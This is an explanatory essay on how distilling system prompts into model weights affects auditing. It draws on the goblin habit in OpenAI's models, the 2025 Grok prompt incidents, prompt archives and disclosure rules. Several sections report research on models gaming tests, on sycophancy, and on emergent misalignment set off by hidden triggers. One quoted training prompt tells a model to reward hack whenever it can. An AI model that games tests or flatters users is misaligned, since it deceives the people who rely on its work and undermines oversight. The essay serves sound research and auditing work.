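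The gains have several likely causes. One is the extra practice that training provides, which Ye and colleagues credit in their experiments with lessons from earlier problems. The prompt may also have made the teacher perform worse. *UniSD* (2026), which describes a related self-distillation method, reports an average score of 73.3 for the student without added text and 69.0 for the best prompted version of the original model. On a programming test, however, adding examples to the original model's prompt had lowered its score from 80.5 to 76.2 or less, so a student could beat the prompted model there without learning anything. Students can also do better because they fail to copy their teachers' mistakes, as *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* found with image classifiers.

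A distilled model that scores higher doesn't necessarily copy its teacher's answers or reasoning more closely. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled larger language models into smaller ones and found no significant link between how well a student did on mathematics tasks and how often it agreed with its teacher. Students that did well didn't always follow the teacher's steps either, although the researchers measured this by word overlap, which also penalises the same reasoning in different words.

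For an auditor, an improvement counts as a departure from the prompted model's behaviour, just as any other change does. The source prompt no longer fully describes a student that classifies about 20% more texts correctly than the prompted model did. The student learned some of its behaviour from the training queries. That behaviour may be harmless or even welcome, but nobody wrote it down, so an auditor can't find it by reading the prompt.

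### Testing the right model

Suppose the shop's auditor approved the prompted assistant in spring, and the shop distilled the prompt in summer. The spring results are still good evidence of how the shop wanted its assistant to behave, but the auditor hasn't tested the model that now answers customers. The auditor has to repeat the tests on the distilled model, without the prompt but with any other text the shop normally supplies. The auditor can then compare the new answers with the old ones and examine each one that changed.

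An auditor might put the source prompt back into the distilled model to check whether the training worked, but neither the spring tests nor the summer training covered that combination. If the answers get worse, the distilled model may still work properly without the prompt. If they improve, the training may have been incomplete, or the prompt may be adding to a behaviour the model has already learned. To separate these effects, the auditor would need to run the same questions through the original and distilled models, each with the prompt, without it, and with unrelated text of the same length. Even then, an unchanged answer could mean that the distilled model has absorbed the prompt, that the prompt never affected that question, or that the developer used anchoring to train the model to ignore it.

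## Does the behaviour spread beyond the situations the prompt was meant for?

A behaviour that a model learns under one prompt can appear under other prompts, or with no prompt at all. Context distillation relies on this, but it also happens when developers don't want it. How far a behaviour spreads depends partly on which prompts the developer uses when generating the training answers, training on them and running the finished model.

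### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models acquired a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

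Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

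OpenAI had trained the model in this personality by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system gives each of the model's answers a reward and training makes the highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

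This accounted for the goblins under the Nerdy prompt but not for those elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. To use invented figures, goblins might have gone from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100 answers with the prompt, and from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 answers without it. At those rates, anyone checking a few hundred answers without the prompt would probably have found no goblins before or after the rise.

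Later training reinforced the habit. OpenAI used some of the model's own answers as examples for fine-tuning, so as goblins became more common in the answers, they became more common in the examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, whose system prompt had given rise to the goblin habit. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction against it to the system prompt. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt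 Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* reports that the prompt, which is more than 3,500 words long, twice instructs the model never to talk about goblins or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

OpenAI used reinforcement learning under the Nerdy prompt and later reused the outputs. It wasn't trying to make the model nerdy without the prompt, as deliberate context distillation would. Reusing the outputs could have had much the same effect if answers written under the prompt went into the fine-tuning data without it, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they did. It also doesn't report training a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. The parallel rise is good circumstantial evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training, but it doesn't show how much of the spread came from the reward and how much from the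 reuse.

### Why some habits stay put

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the goblin habit in small open models. They told a language model to include the word "Goblin" in every answer, collected its answers to a wide range of requests, and fine-tuned other models on those answers, using one of 15 system prompts in each run. They did the same with three other behaviours: short reasoning, agreeing with users who are wrong, and writing programs that pass the visible tests without solving the problem. Training two models on each combination of behaviour and prompt took 120 experiments. The training data for each behaviour stayed the same while the system prompt changed, so differences in how far the behaviour spread should come from the prompt.

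The researchers measured how narrow each behaviour was by subtracting its average rate under the other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. If a model mentions goblins in 95% of answers under the training prompt and in 35% under the others, the gap is 60 points. The habit of mentioning goblins spread widely when it was trained under "You are a helpful assistant", but was largely confined to the training prompt when it was trained under some other prompts.

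Zhao and colleagues could partly predict before training how much a behaviour would spread, by comparing the model's activations under each prompt with those under the default prompt. The more the activations differed, the less the behaviour spread, with a correlation of 0.72 for the 4-billion-weight Qwen model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-weight Llama model. They suggest that a prompt close to the default calls up the model's usual persona, which influences all its answers, so training under that prompt changes its behaviour in other situations too.

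Earlier training also affects how far the behaviour spreads. In one experiment, the researchers first trained a model to answer under a playful prompt as it did by default. When they then trained it to be sycophantic under that prompt, the gap was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the first step. Context distillation also brings a model's behaviour with and without a prompt closer together, so it might make later training under that prompt spread further, though Zhao and colleagues didn't test this. If our online shop distilled its prompt in summer and did more training with the prompt in autumn, it couldn't assume that the autumn changes would appear only with the prompt.

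A written ban like the one in Codex may only partly undo what a model has learned. Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen model to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, and it then accepted all of them. An instruction to refuse lowered the acceptance rate to 26.2%, compared with 0% for the original model. Adding a KL penalty during training to keep the model's reference persona from changing worked better. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty cut test-gaming from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model still became more accurate.

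### Training on honest answers can teach cheating

A model can learn a bad habit even after developers remove every example of it from the training data, as Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with tests, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating a particular input as a special case. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly.

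The experiment used a form of context distillation with a filter in the middle:

1. Generate answers under a system prompt that tells the model to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution".
2. Discard every answer that games the tests.
3. Train the model on the remaining answers without the system prompt.

Under that prompt, the model gamed the tests 28% of the time. The researchers generated ten answers to each problem and used a language model as a judge to select honest ones. They then checked the selection by hand and removed two or three dishonest answers that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples.

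After training on these honest answers, the model gamed the tests significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the system prompt in place during training, the honest answers made the model game the tests less often.

Azarbal and colleagues think the model learned from the reasoning it had written before each program. In half of the honest answers, this reasoning mentioned the tests. In 32% the model said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that a test was wrong. In one answer, the model considered adding special cases to get around the wrong results, then wrote a correct program anyway. Training on such an answer makes the model more likely to write an honest program, but also more likely to think about cheating, and on the next problem it may cheat.

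The team also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Test-gaming rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already gamed the tests often before this training. All of them still gamed the tests more than they did after training with the prompt left in. This suggests that the content of the reasoning matters. However, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, which may also have picked up traits from features of its own text unrelated to cheating.

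The experiment was small and covered only this task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers didn't train on the programs alone, without the reasoning, which would be the obvious way to check their explanation. They also say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models game tests today. But the result shows that an auditor can't judge a training file by its final answers alone. Suppose the shop generated its answers under a prompt to avoid refunds wherever possible, then discarded every answer that refused a valid claim. The remaining answers would all be correct, but their reasoning might still include attempts to find excuses for refusing, and the file wouldn't contain the prompt that led to those attempts.

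### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If removing a prompt before training helps a bad habit spread, adding one might contain it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea, in a method of the same name, to training data that contains both useful skills and bad habits. The developer leaves the bad answers in the data but adds to each training prompt an instruction to produce the bad behaviour. For programs that cheat on tests, the instruction might be to write code that works only on the visible test case. The developer drops the instruction when the model goes into use.

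The loss function suggests why this could work. Suppose the model would ordinarily give the first token of a training answer a probability of 0.01. The loss at that token is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, so training changes the weights a lot to make such an opening more likely. If the added instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is only about 0.1 and the model has little left to learn from that token. The model can still learn whatever the instruction doesn't account for, such as how to write correct Python.

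Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. In four of their five tests, instructions that drew more bad behaviour from the untrained model also tended to give better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth test used a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. None of the prompts made it cheat before training, but inoculation still worked, perhaps because the model learned to follow instructions during the same training.

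The researchers tried the method on four kinds of bad data:

- **Cheating on tests.** They trained a 7-billion-weight model only on programs that cheated. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it wrote more correct programs than it had before training.
- **A misleading pattern.** In a set of restaurant reviews, those that mentioned ambience always had high ratings. The best prompt, which told the model to rate such reviews higher, prevented most of the loss of accuracy that this pattern caused.
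- **Sycophancy.** The training data showed the model praising users whose answers to a mathematics problem were always right. Most prompts that told the model to assume the user was right made it less likely to endorse wrong answers later.
- **Toxic replies.** The model learned from online arguments that were both persuasive and rude. Four of the five prompts made its replies less toxic than a safety instruction added only after training.

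Unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", did much worse. Small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

This may help explain why the model also mentioned goblins outside the Nerdy personality. The Nerdy prompt was present whenever the reward applied, so in a sense it could have served as an inoculation prompt. But it told the model to use playful language in general, and the parts that OpenAI has published don't mention creatures. By the logic of inoculation, an instruction to mention goblins might have confined them to the Nerdy personality. Nobody has reported testing this.

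Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time when the training prompt included an inoculating sentence, and almost never once the sentence was removed. *Steering RL Training*, which compared several defences, found only modest protection, some loss of performance and large differences between runs. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has nevertheless used inoculation in some of the riskier training of Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

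### What brings the behaviour back

Inoculation ties a behaviour to a prompt but leaves the behaviour in the model. Africa and Holmes showed this by repeating the test-cheating experiment on three newer models with 27 to 32 billion weights. After ordinary training on the bad data, the models cheated on 87% to 99% of new problems, compared with 5% to 6% after a version of inoculation that mixes in clean examples. But restoring the inoculation prompt, or using a close variant, raised the rate to between 76% and 81%. Training doesn't account for all of this cheating, because the original models also cheated when told to, one of them 97% of the time.

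A prompt can bring a behaviour back without asking for it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, a model that has learned to write insecure code may start to praise Nazis. Inoculation prevented this on standard test questions, but the misbehaviour returned when the researchers added the inoculation prompt, a harmless prompt of similar form, or even one that meant the opposite. A customer who adds "You never give dangerous advice" to a model's prompt could in principle set off the behaviour that the instruction forbids. The effect was weaker when the models trained on answers they had written themselves, or on answers that included reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

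An ordinary question can also trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip. An auditor who used only general questions would have passed this model.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that similarity between the activations two prompts produce predicts better than text alone which prompts will bring the behaviour back. Auditors therefore can't rely on similar wording to find these triggers, and outsiders who can only query a model can't measure its activations.

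Africa and Holmes tried to stop the English prompt from triggering the behaviour by replacing it with an invented token that users can't type. They first trained the token to stand for the bad behaviour, then used it for inoculation, and then removed it from the model's vocabulary. In tests on reckless advice and similar data, typing the English prompt produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after the clean-example version of inoculation, and at most 8% of the time after inoculation with the invented token. But the method failed against sycophancy and harassment, and on two of the three models, an attacker with access to the weights could find a prompt that restored part of the behaviour. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it.

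### Changing the prompt between steps

In recontextualisation, as Africa and Holmes describe it, the developer generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains the model on them under a prompt that permits it. Suppose a model games tests 5% of the time when told not to and 40% of the time when told that it may. Training on the answers from the 5% condition under the permissive prompt teaches the model to behave well even when it has permission not to. The developer hopes that the model will then also behave better under an ordinary prompt.

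Azarbal and colleagues used the same word for the opposite change to the prompt. They generated answers under a prompt that encouraged cheating, then trained the model on those answers without the prompt, and cheating increased. So readers can't tell from the term alone whether a developer was trying to suppress a behaviour or encourage it.

Inoculation prompting and recontextualisation can be hard to tell apart in reinforcement learning, because both may put a permissive prompt in the training input, and the training files could look identical. In a comment on a related project, Azarbal explains that in inoculation the model writes its answers with the permissive prompt in place, whereas in recontextualisation it writes them without that prompt and the developer adds it only to compute the loss.

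A developer can also change the prompt between training and use. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) added a description of the grader and its faults to each training prompt, then described a better grader when they ran the model. In one experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased ones. The model treated opposing sides even-handedly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. It scored 82.0% before training on the articles, so labelling them prevented only part of the drop.

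In the second experiment, the reward favoured agreeing with users' sums, and the training prompt stated how easily the grader could be swayed. When the prompt used after training described a strict grader, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. But the method worked in only six of the nine runs.

### The prompts an auditor needs

The table shows which prompt each method uses at each stage.

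| Method | Generating answers | Training on them | Using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary context distillation | Source prompt | None | None |
| Nerdy reward training | Nerdy prompt | Nerdy prompt | Any |
| Azarbal and colleagues' experiment | Encourages cheating | None | With and without the prompt |
| Inoculation prompting | Varies | Asks for the bad behaviour | Ordinary prompt |
| Recontextualisation | Discourages the bad behaviour | Permits it | Ordinary prompt |
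| Harris and colleagues' method | Varies | Describes a flawed grader | Describes a better grader |

An auditor who has only one of these prompts can easily misread what the developer was doing. One inoculation prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) instructs the model to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and describes this as helpful, aligned behaviour. An auditor who found only that prompt in a company's training records might conclude that the company wanted a model that cheats. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, the training prompt looks harmless, and the problem appears only in the prompt used to generate the answers. The system prompt in use also matters, because the same weights can pass a test under one system prompt and fail it under another.

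In on-policy context distillation, only the teacher receives the source prompt, which it uses when scoring the student's answers. The training record therefore has to include whatever produced the scores. In OpenAI's case, that was the reward that favoured mentions of goblins.

The records may also have to cover earlier models. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy prompt, so an auditor who asked only for its prompts would have found an instruction against goblins but no explanation for it. OpenAI found the explanation because it could sort an earlier model's responses by personality and compare the rewards for individual answers. When a developer trains on a model's answers, an auditor can trace a habit this way only if each answer is still labelled with the model and prompt that produced it.

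## What can an auditor do with a visible prompt that is lost without it?

An auditor who can see a system prompt can read it, compare it with earlier versions, and delete a sentence and rerun the model. They can also trace a behaviour to a particular line, undo a change immediately, and confirm which version was used to answer a given customer. After distillation, the model's input no longer contains the prompt, so the auditor can't read it there, and the other five tasks become slower or less conclusive.

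### One refund limit, before and after distillation

Suppose our online shop cut its refund limit from 30 days to 14 on 1 March. In April, a customer complains that the assistant refused to refund boots she had bought 20 days earlier, and an auditor investigates. The table shows what the auditor would do if the shop still sent its prompt with every request, and what they would do if the shop had distilled the March prompt into the model.

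| Operation | Prompt still in use | Prompt distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rule | Find "14 days" in the text | Ask about purchases of different ages and see where the answers change |
| Compare versions | Spot the one number that changed on 1 March | Compare two files in which millions of weights may differ |
| Delete a sentence and rerun | Remove the refund sentence and ask about the boots again | Distil again from a prompt without that sentence, then ask |
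| Trace the refusal to a line | Remove each sentence in turn until the refusal stops | Repeat the training once for each sentence |
| Reverse the change | Type 30 in place of 14 | Restore the February weights or train again |
| Confirm the version | Look up the prompt logged with the April conversation | Look up the model version, then test that model |

Questioning the model is a fairly good way to find a numerical limit. If the model answers consistently, six questions are enough to find a limit from 1 to 64 days, because each answer halves the range. But the auditor has to know there is a limit to look for. An auditor who could read the prompt would also notice an instruction they had never thought to ask about, such as one telling the assistant not to mention customers' legal right to return faulty goods.

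If the shop kept its source prompt, the auditor can still find "14 days" there and confirm what the shop wanted. The auditor can't tell from the prompt what the model actually learned.

Even when the prompt is visible, deleting one sentence at a time can miss what causes a behaviour. If one sentence sets the limit and another tells the assistant to follow a returns policy that also gives 14 days, deleting either one leaves the refusal in place. To catch this in a prompt of 40 sentences, the auditor would have to try deleting all 780 pairs, which is tedious but only requires running the model more often. After distillation, even the 40 single deletions require 40 training runs, or about $680 at the roughly $17 per run that Han and colleagues paid for small models. The auditor would also have to repeat some runs, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

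Restoring the February weights, unlike editing a prompt, also removes everything else the shop has trained into the model since then, including any corrections. The shop could instead add a prompt to the distilled model giving the limit as 30 days, but the prompt would conflict with the model's training, and somebody would have to test which one the model follows.

### The Grok incidents of 2025

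In 2025, outsiders tried several of these operations on Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to users on the social network X. In February, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, it brought up "white genocide" in replies to unrelated posts, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI blamed both on unauthorised changes to the prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

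The May change happened at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, and the behaviour lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Whoever made it had bypassed the existing review, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for such incidents around the clock.

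A worse incident began over the 4 July weekend, when xAI updated the public prompt to tell Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, as Czopek (2025) describes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* On 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that users were also blaming a new instruction to assume that the media are biased. Because the prompt was public, users could connect the change in behaviour to particular sentences within days.

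xAI gave a different explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours, until the company disabled the bot the next afternoon, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI blamed these instructions rather than the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes.

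So the May behaviour ended within hours and the July behaviour within a day. The goblin behaviour in OpenAI's models was in the weights, and it continued after its cause was found and appeared in the next model. But a prompt is also quick to change for the worse, as when a single employee changed one in May.

Because xAI published its prompts, outsiders could check its account of what happened in July. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one instruction the company blamed, about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, appeared nowhere in the published prompt history. But xAI updated that history by hand, so readers couldn't use it to confirm which prompt was running at any given moment.

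Reporters could also rerun old versions of a prompt. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's developer interface, using system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the July instruction to be politically incorrect, it named the left. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that by 11 July the updates had moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues. A business version of Grok without these instructions was much more neutral.

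This is a deletion test done by outsiders, and it is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant. It doesn't reproduce exactly what users of X received, because that bot may have had other instructions or a different version of the model. Still, the reporters could recreate May's Grok in July by pasting in its prompt. If xAI had trained each change into the weights, the reporters would have needed the May weights.

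### A prompt was never a complete specification

A defender of distillation can argue that the auditor loses less than it seems, because a prompt's effect depends on the weights, models don't always follow their prompts, and most outsiders never see the prompts anyway.

Grok also provides evidence for this side. In July 2025, Simon Willison asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict (Willison 2025, *Grok*). Before answering, it searched X for Musk's opinions. The system prompt, which Grok readily repeated, contained no instruction to do that and told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

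Willison guessed that Grok's reasoning started from the fact that xAI built it and moved to who owned xAI. Days later the company confirmed something close to this, saying that when Grok was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. To fix this, xAI added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis" and another telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, as Willison (2025) found in the public record of changes. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model.

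The same words can also work differently in different models. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now has a separate system prompt for each model, because the newest models do better with fewer rules and examples, while older ones still get the full text. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that even the team is not completely confident that a prompt change improves the output, and that they rely on large sets of tests to avoid making things worse.

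Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, looked at what system prompts change inside models. They took 17 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and ran 100 general questions through each one, with no system prompt and then with each of 20 short ones. At every layer, they compared the activations in the two cases. Let X hold the activations without the prompt and Y those with it, with one row per token and each column shifted so that it averages zero. The similarity score is

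‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1. With only one activation per token, it is simply the squared correlation. If three tokens have the values −1, 0 and 1 without the prompt and −1, 0.5 and 0.5 with it, the score is 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.75. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed when its average score fell below 0.95.

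The results depended heavily on the kind of instruction. These are the average shares of layers changed in the 14 smaller models:

| Kind of prompt | Layers changed, % |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3 |
| Output format | 44.5 |
| Subject area | 26.2 |
| Safety | 7.3 |
| Minimal | 4.9 |

In Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, persona prompts changed about 65 of the 80 layers, while safety prompts changed about 7. In the smaller models, a simple classifier could still identify the kind of prompt from the activations at any layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%, so the safety prompts did reach the model. But they changed little else, which Usama and Chang argue is why attackers get past them so easily.

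That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The test questions were general, harmless ones about facts, reasoning and creative writing, so there was little reason for an instruction to refuse dangerous requests to change how the model processed them. The same objection applies to the finding that "You have no restrictions" changed almost exactly the same layers as the safety prompts, and the study didn't include any jailbreaks. It better supports a more modest claim, that two sentences of similar length can differ enormously in how much they change the model's processing. In our shop's prompt, "answer in French" probably affects the processing of every message, and the refund limit only a few.

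All this is a strong case against relying on reading alone, but a much weaker one against the other operations. When an auditor deletes the refund sentence and asks about the boots again, the result already reflects how that sentence affects the model's behaviour, including whether the model follows it. The auditor of a distilled model also has to test, but can no longer change one prompt sentence at a time and watch the effect.

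### What outsiders can see now

Whether outsiders lose anything depends on what the developer was publishing. xAI still has a public collection of Grok's prompts. Anthropic's prompt archive for its Claude apps goes back to 2024 and includes revisions made between model releases.

An auditor can easily compare versions of a visible prompt. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) turned the archive of Claude's system prompts into a dated history that shows every changed word and automatically checks for new versions each day. He has an OpenAI model summarise the changes because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own instructions. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic added a long section against reproducing lyrics and drawing copyrighted characters, within days of the news that two music publishers were suing it. The timing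 suggests the lawsuit was a motive, though Anthropic didn't state one.

Deletions are harder to interpret. The Fable 5 prompt told Claude not to foster over-reliance on itself, never to ask a person to keep talking, and never to thank someone merely for reaching out. The 5.1 prompt has no such paragraph. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) suggests that the paragraph may have made conversations end too abruptly or reduced use of the product. Anthropic could also have trained the behaviour into the model and dropped the paragraph as unnecessary, and the published prompt would be the same in all three cases.

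An instruction can also move out of public view. Fable 5's prompt explained when Claude could end an abusive conversation, and Fable 5.1's doesn't. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about this, it described detailed rules and attributed them to blocks of text that the system adds depending on which features are switched on. Anthropic doesn't publish those blocks. A model's description of its own input is weak evidence, but an auditor who compared only the published prompts might have concluded that the rules were gone or were now in the weights.

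The archive also omits the descriptions of Claude's tools and the prompts of other products, including Claude Code. Outsiders fill some of these gaps. Piebald, a software team, extracts Claude Code's prompts within minutes of each release and had recorded changes across 216 versions by June 2026.

### Has training ever replaced a published instruction?

Several years of prompts are on record, so an auditor should be able to find an instruction that a developer removed because the model had been trained to behave that way without it. There are several likely cases, but no developer has confirmed in any of them that it trained a particular line into the model.

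Claude 3.7's prompt contained short fixes for known weaknesses, such as telling the model to count letters step by step. Claude 4's prompt had none of them. Drew Breunig, in an article republished by O'Reilly, reports that the new model could still count the r's in "strawberry", and concludes that training had "almost certainly" replaced the fixes. Anthropic may instead have ended up with a generally better model that didn't need them. Claude 4's prompt also added new fixes. One told Claude not to open with flattery, about a month after OpenAI's GPT-4o became notorious for it. In *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, Breunig (2025) took that to be too little time for new training.

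Claude Opus 4.6's prompt told it to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Opus 4.7's prompt dropped this ban, "presumably because the new model no longer misbehaves", as Willison (2026) writes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. In September 2026 the ban appeared again in the prompt for Fable 5.1, with an added explanation that these words sound disingenuous. Breunig suspects that the habit was hard to train out or was reported too late. Fable is a different model from Opus, so Willison may have been right about Opus 4.7. If he was, the developer had removed the habit from one model but still needed the instruction for another.

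Facts give a clearer example than habits of training replacing prompt text. Opus 4.6's prompt stated that Donald Trump was president, because the model's training data ended too early for it to know this reliably. Opus 4.7 had later training data, and its prompt omits the sentence. Training almost certainly replaced the sentence, though through ordinary exposure to newer documents rather than distillation.

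The largest deletion was in Claude Code. The version 2.0 prompt already lacked some earlier fixes, which *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) describes as apparently "folded into the model". In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had removed over 80% of the prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that much of the old text had corrected behaviours the model should have known, and that "Now Opus 5 just does it" (quoted in The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter*).

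Anthropic attributes this to newer models having better judgement, although it sounds like training taking over from a prompt. For instance, it replaced a strict rule about code comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code. It also moved some material into tool descriptions and into separate files that the model opens when needed. The 80% therefore includes rules that Anthropic abandoned, rules that it moved and rules that the model no longer needs. To tell them apart, an auditor would need a record of why Anthropic removed each line, which its staff presumably have.

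### What the law requires developers to disclose

An auditor can't count on developers to publish their prompts, because publication is mostly voluntary. Three sets of rules require or encourage some disclosure, but none was written with distilled prompts in mind.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to disclosing the system prompt, as Chan explains, but that probably doesn't cover a source prompt that only the teacher received. The code is optional, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that the safety chapter, which contains the commitment, applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to the systems built on them. If our shop distilled its refund rules into such a model, the chapter wouldn't require the shop to disclose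 anything.

The AI Act itself comes closer to covering the training. Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and main design choices, explain the reasons for them, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Context distillation is a training method, so a provider that relied on it for an important behaviour should mention it. But the provider could describe the method accurately without including the source prompt, and the public has no right to see the documentation.

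In the United States, memo M-26-04 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out what federal agencies are to ask of companies that sell them language models. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, documentation such as model cards, resources for users, and a way to report problems. Depending on how it plans to use the model, an agency may also ask what the vendor did in pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text) and post-training (later training that shapes how the model responds). According to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), this can include "system-level prompts" that guide the model's responses, as well as any actions that affect the model's factual accuracy.

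A distilled prompt fits this wording better than the EU's. The memo treats prompts as part of how a vendor develops a model, and a source prompt did give a model instructions on how to respond. If the prompt affected accuracy, the distillation run should count as well. The executive order behind the memo adds another reason to disclose, because it directs developers not to deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor that put a partisan instruction in a published system prompt could argue that users can find it, but it could not argue this if it distilled the instruction and published nothing.

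OMB's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) may not lead to much disclosure in practice. Agencies don't have to ask for the extra information. The memo also exempts models obtained under a free, open-source licence, although agencies should still examine those before use. Lawfare criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for being lenient on existing contracts.

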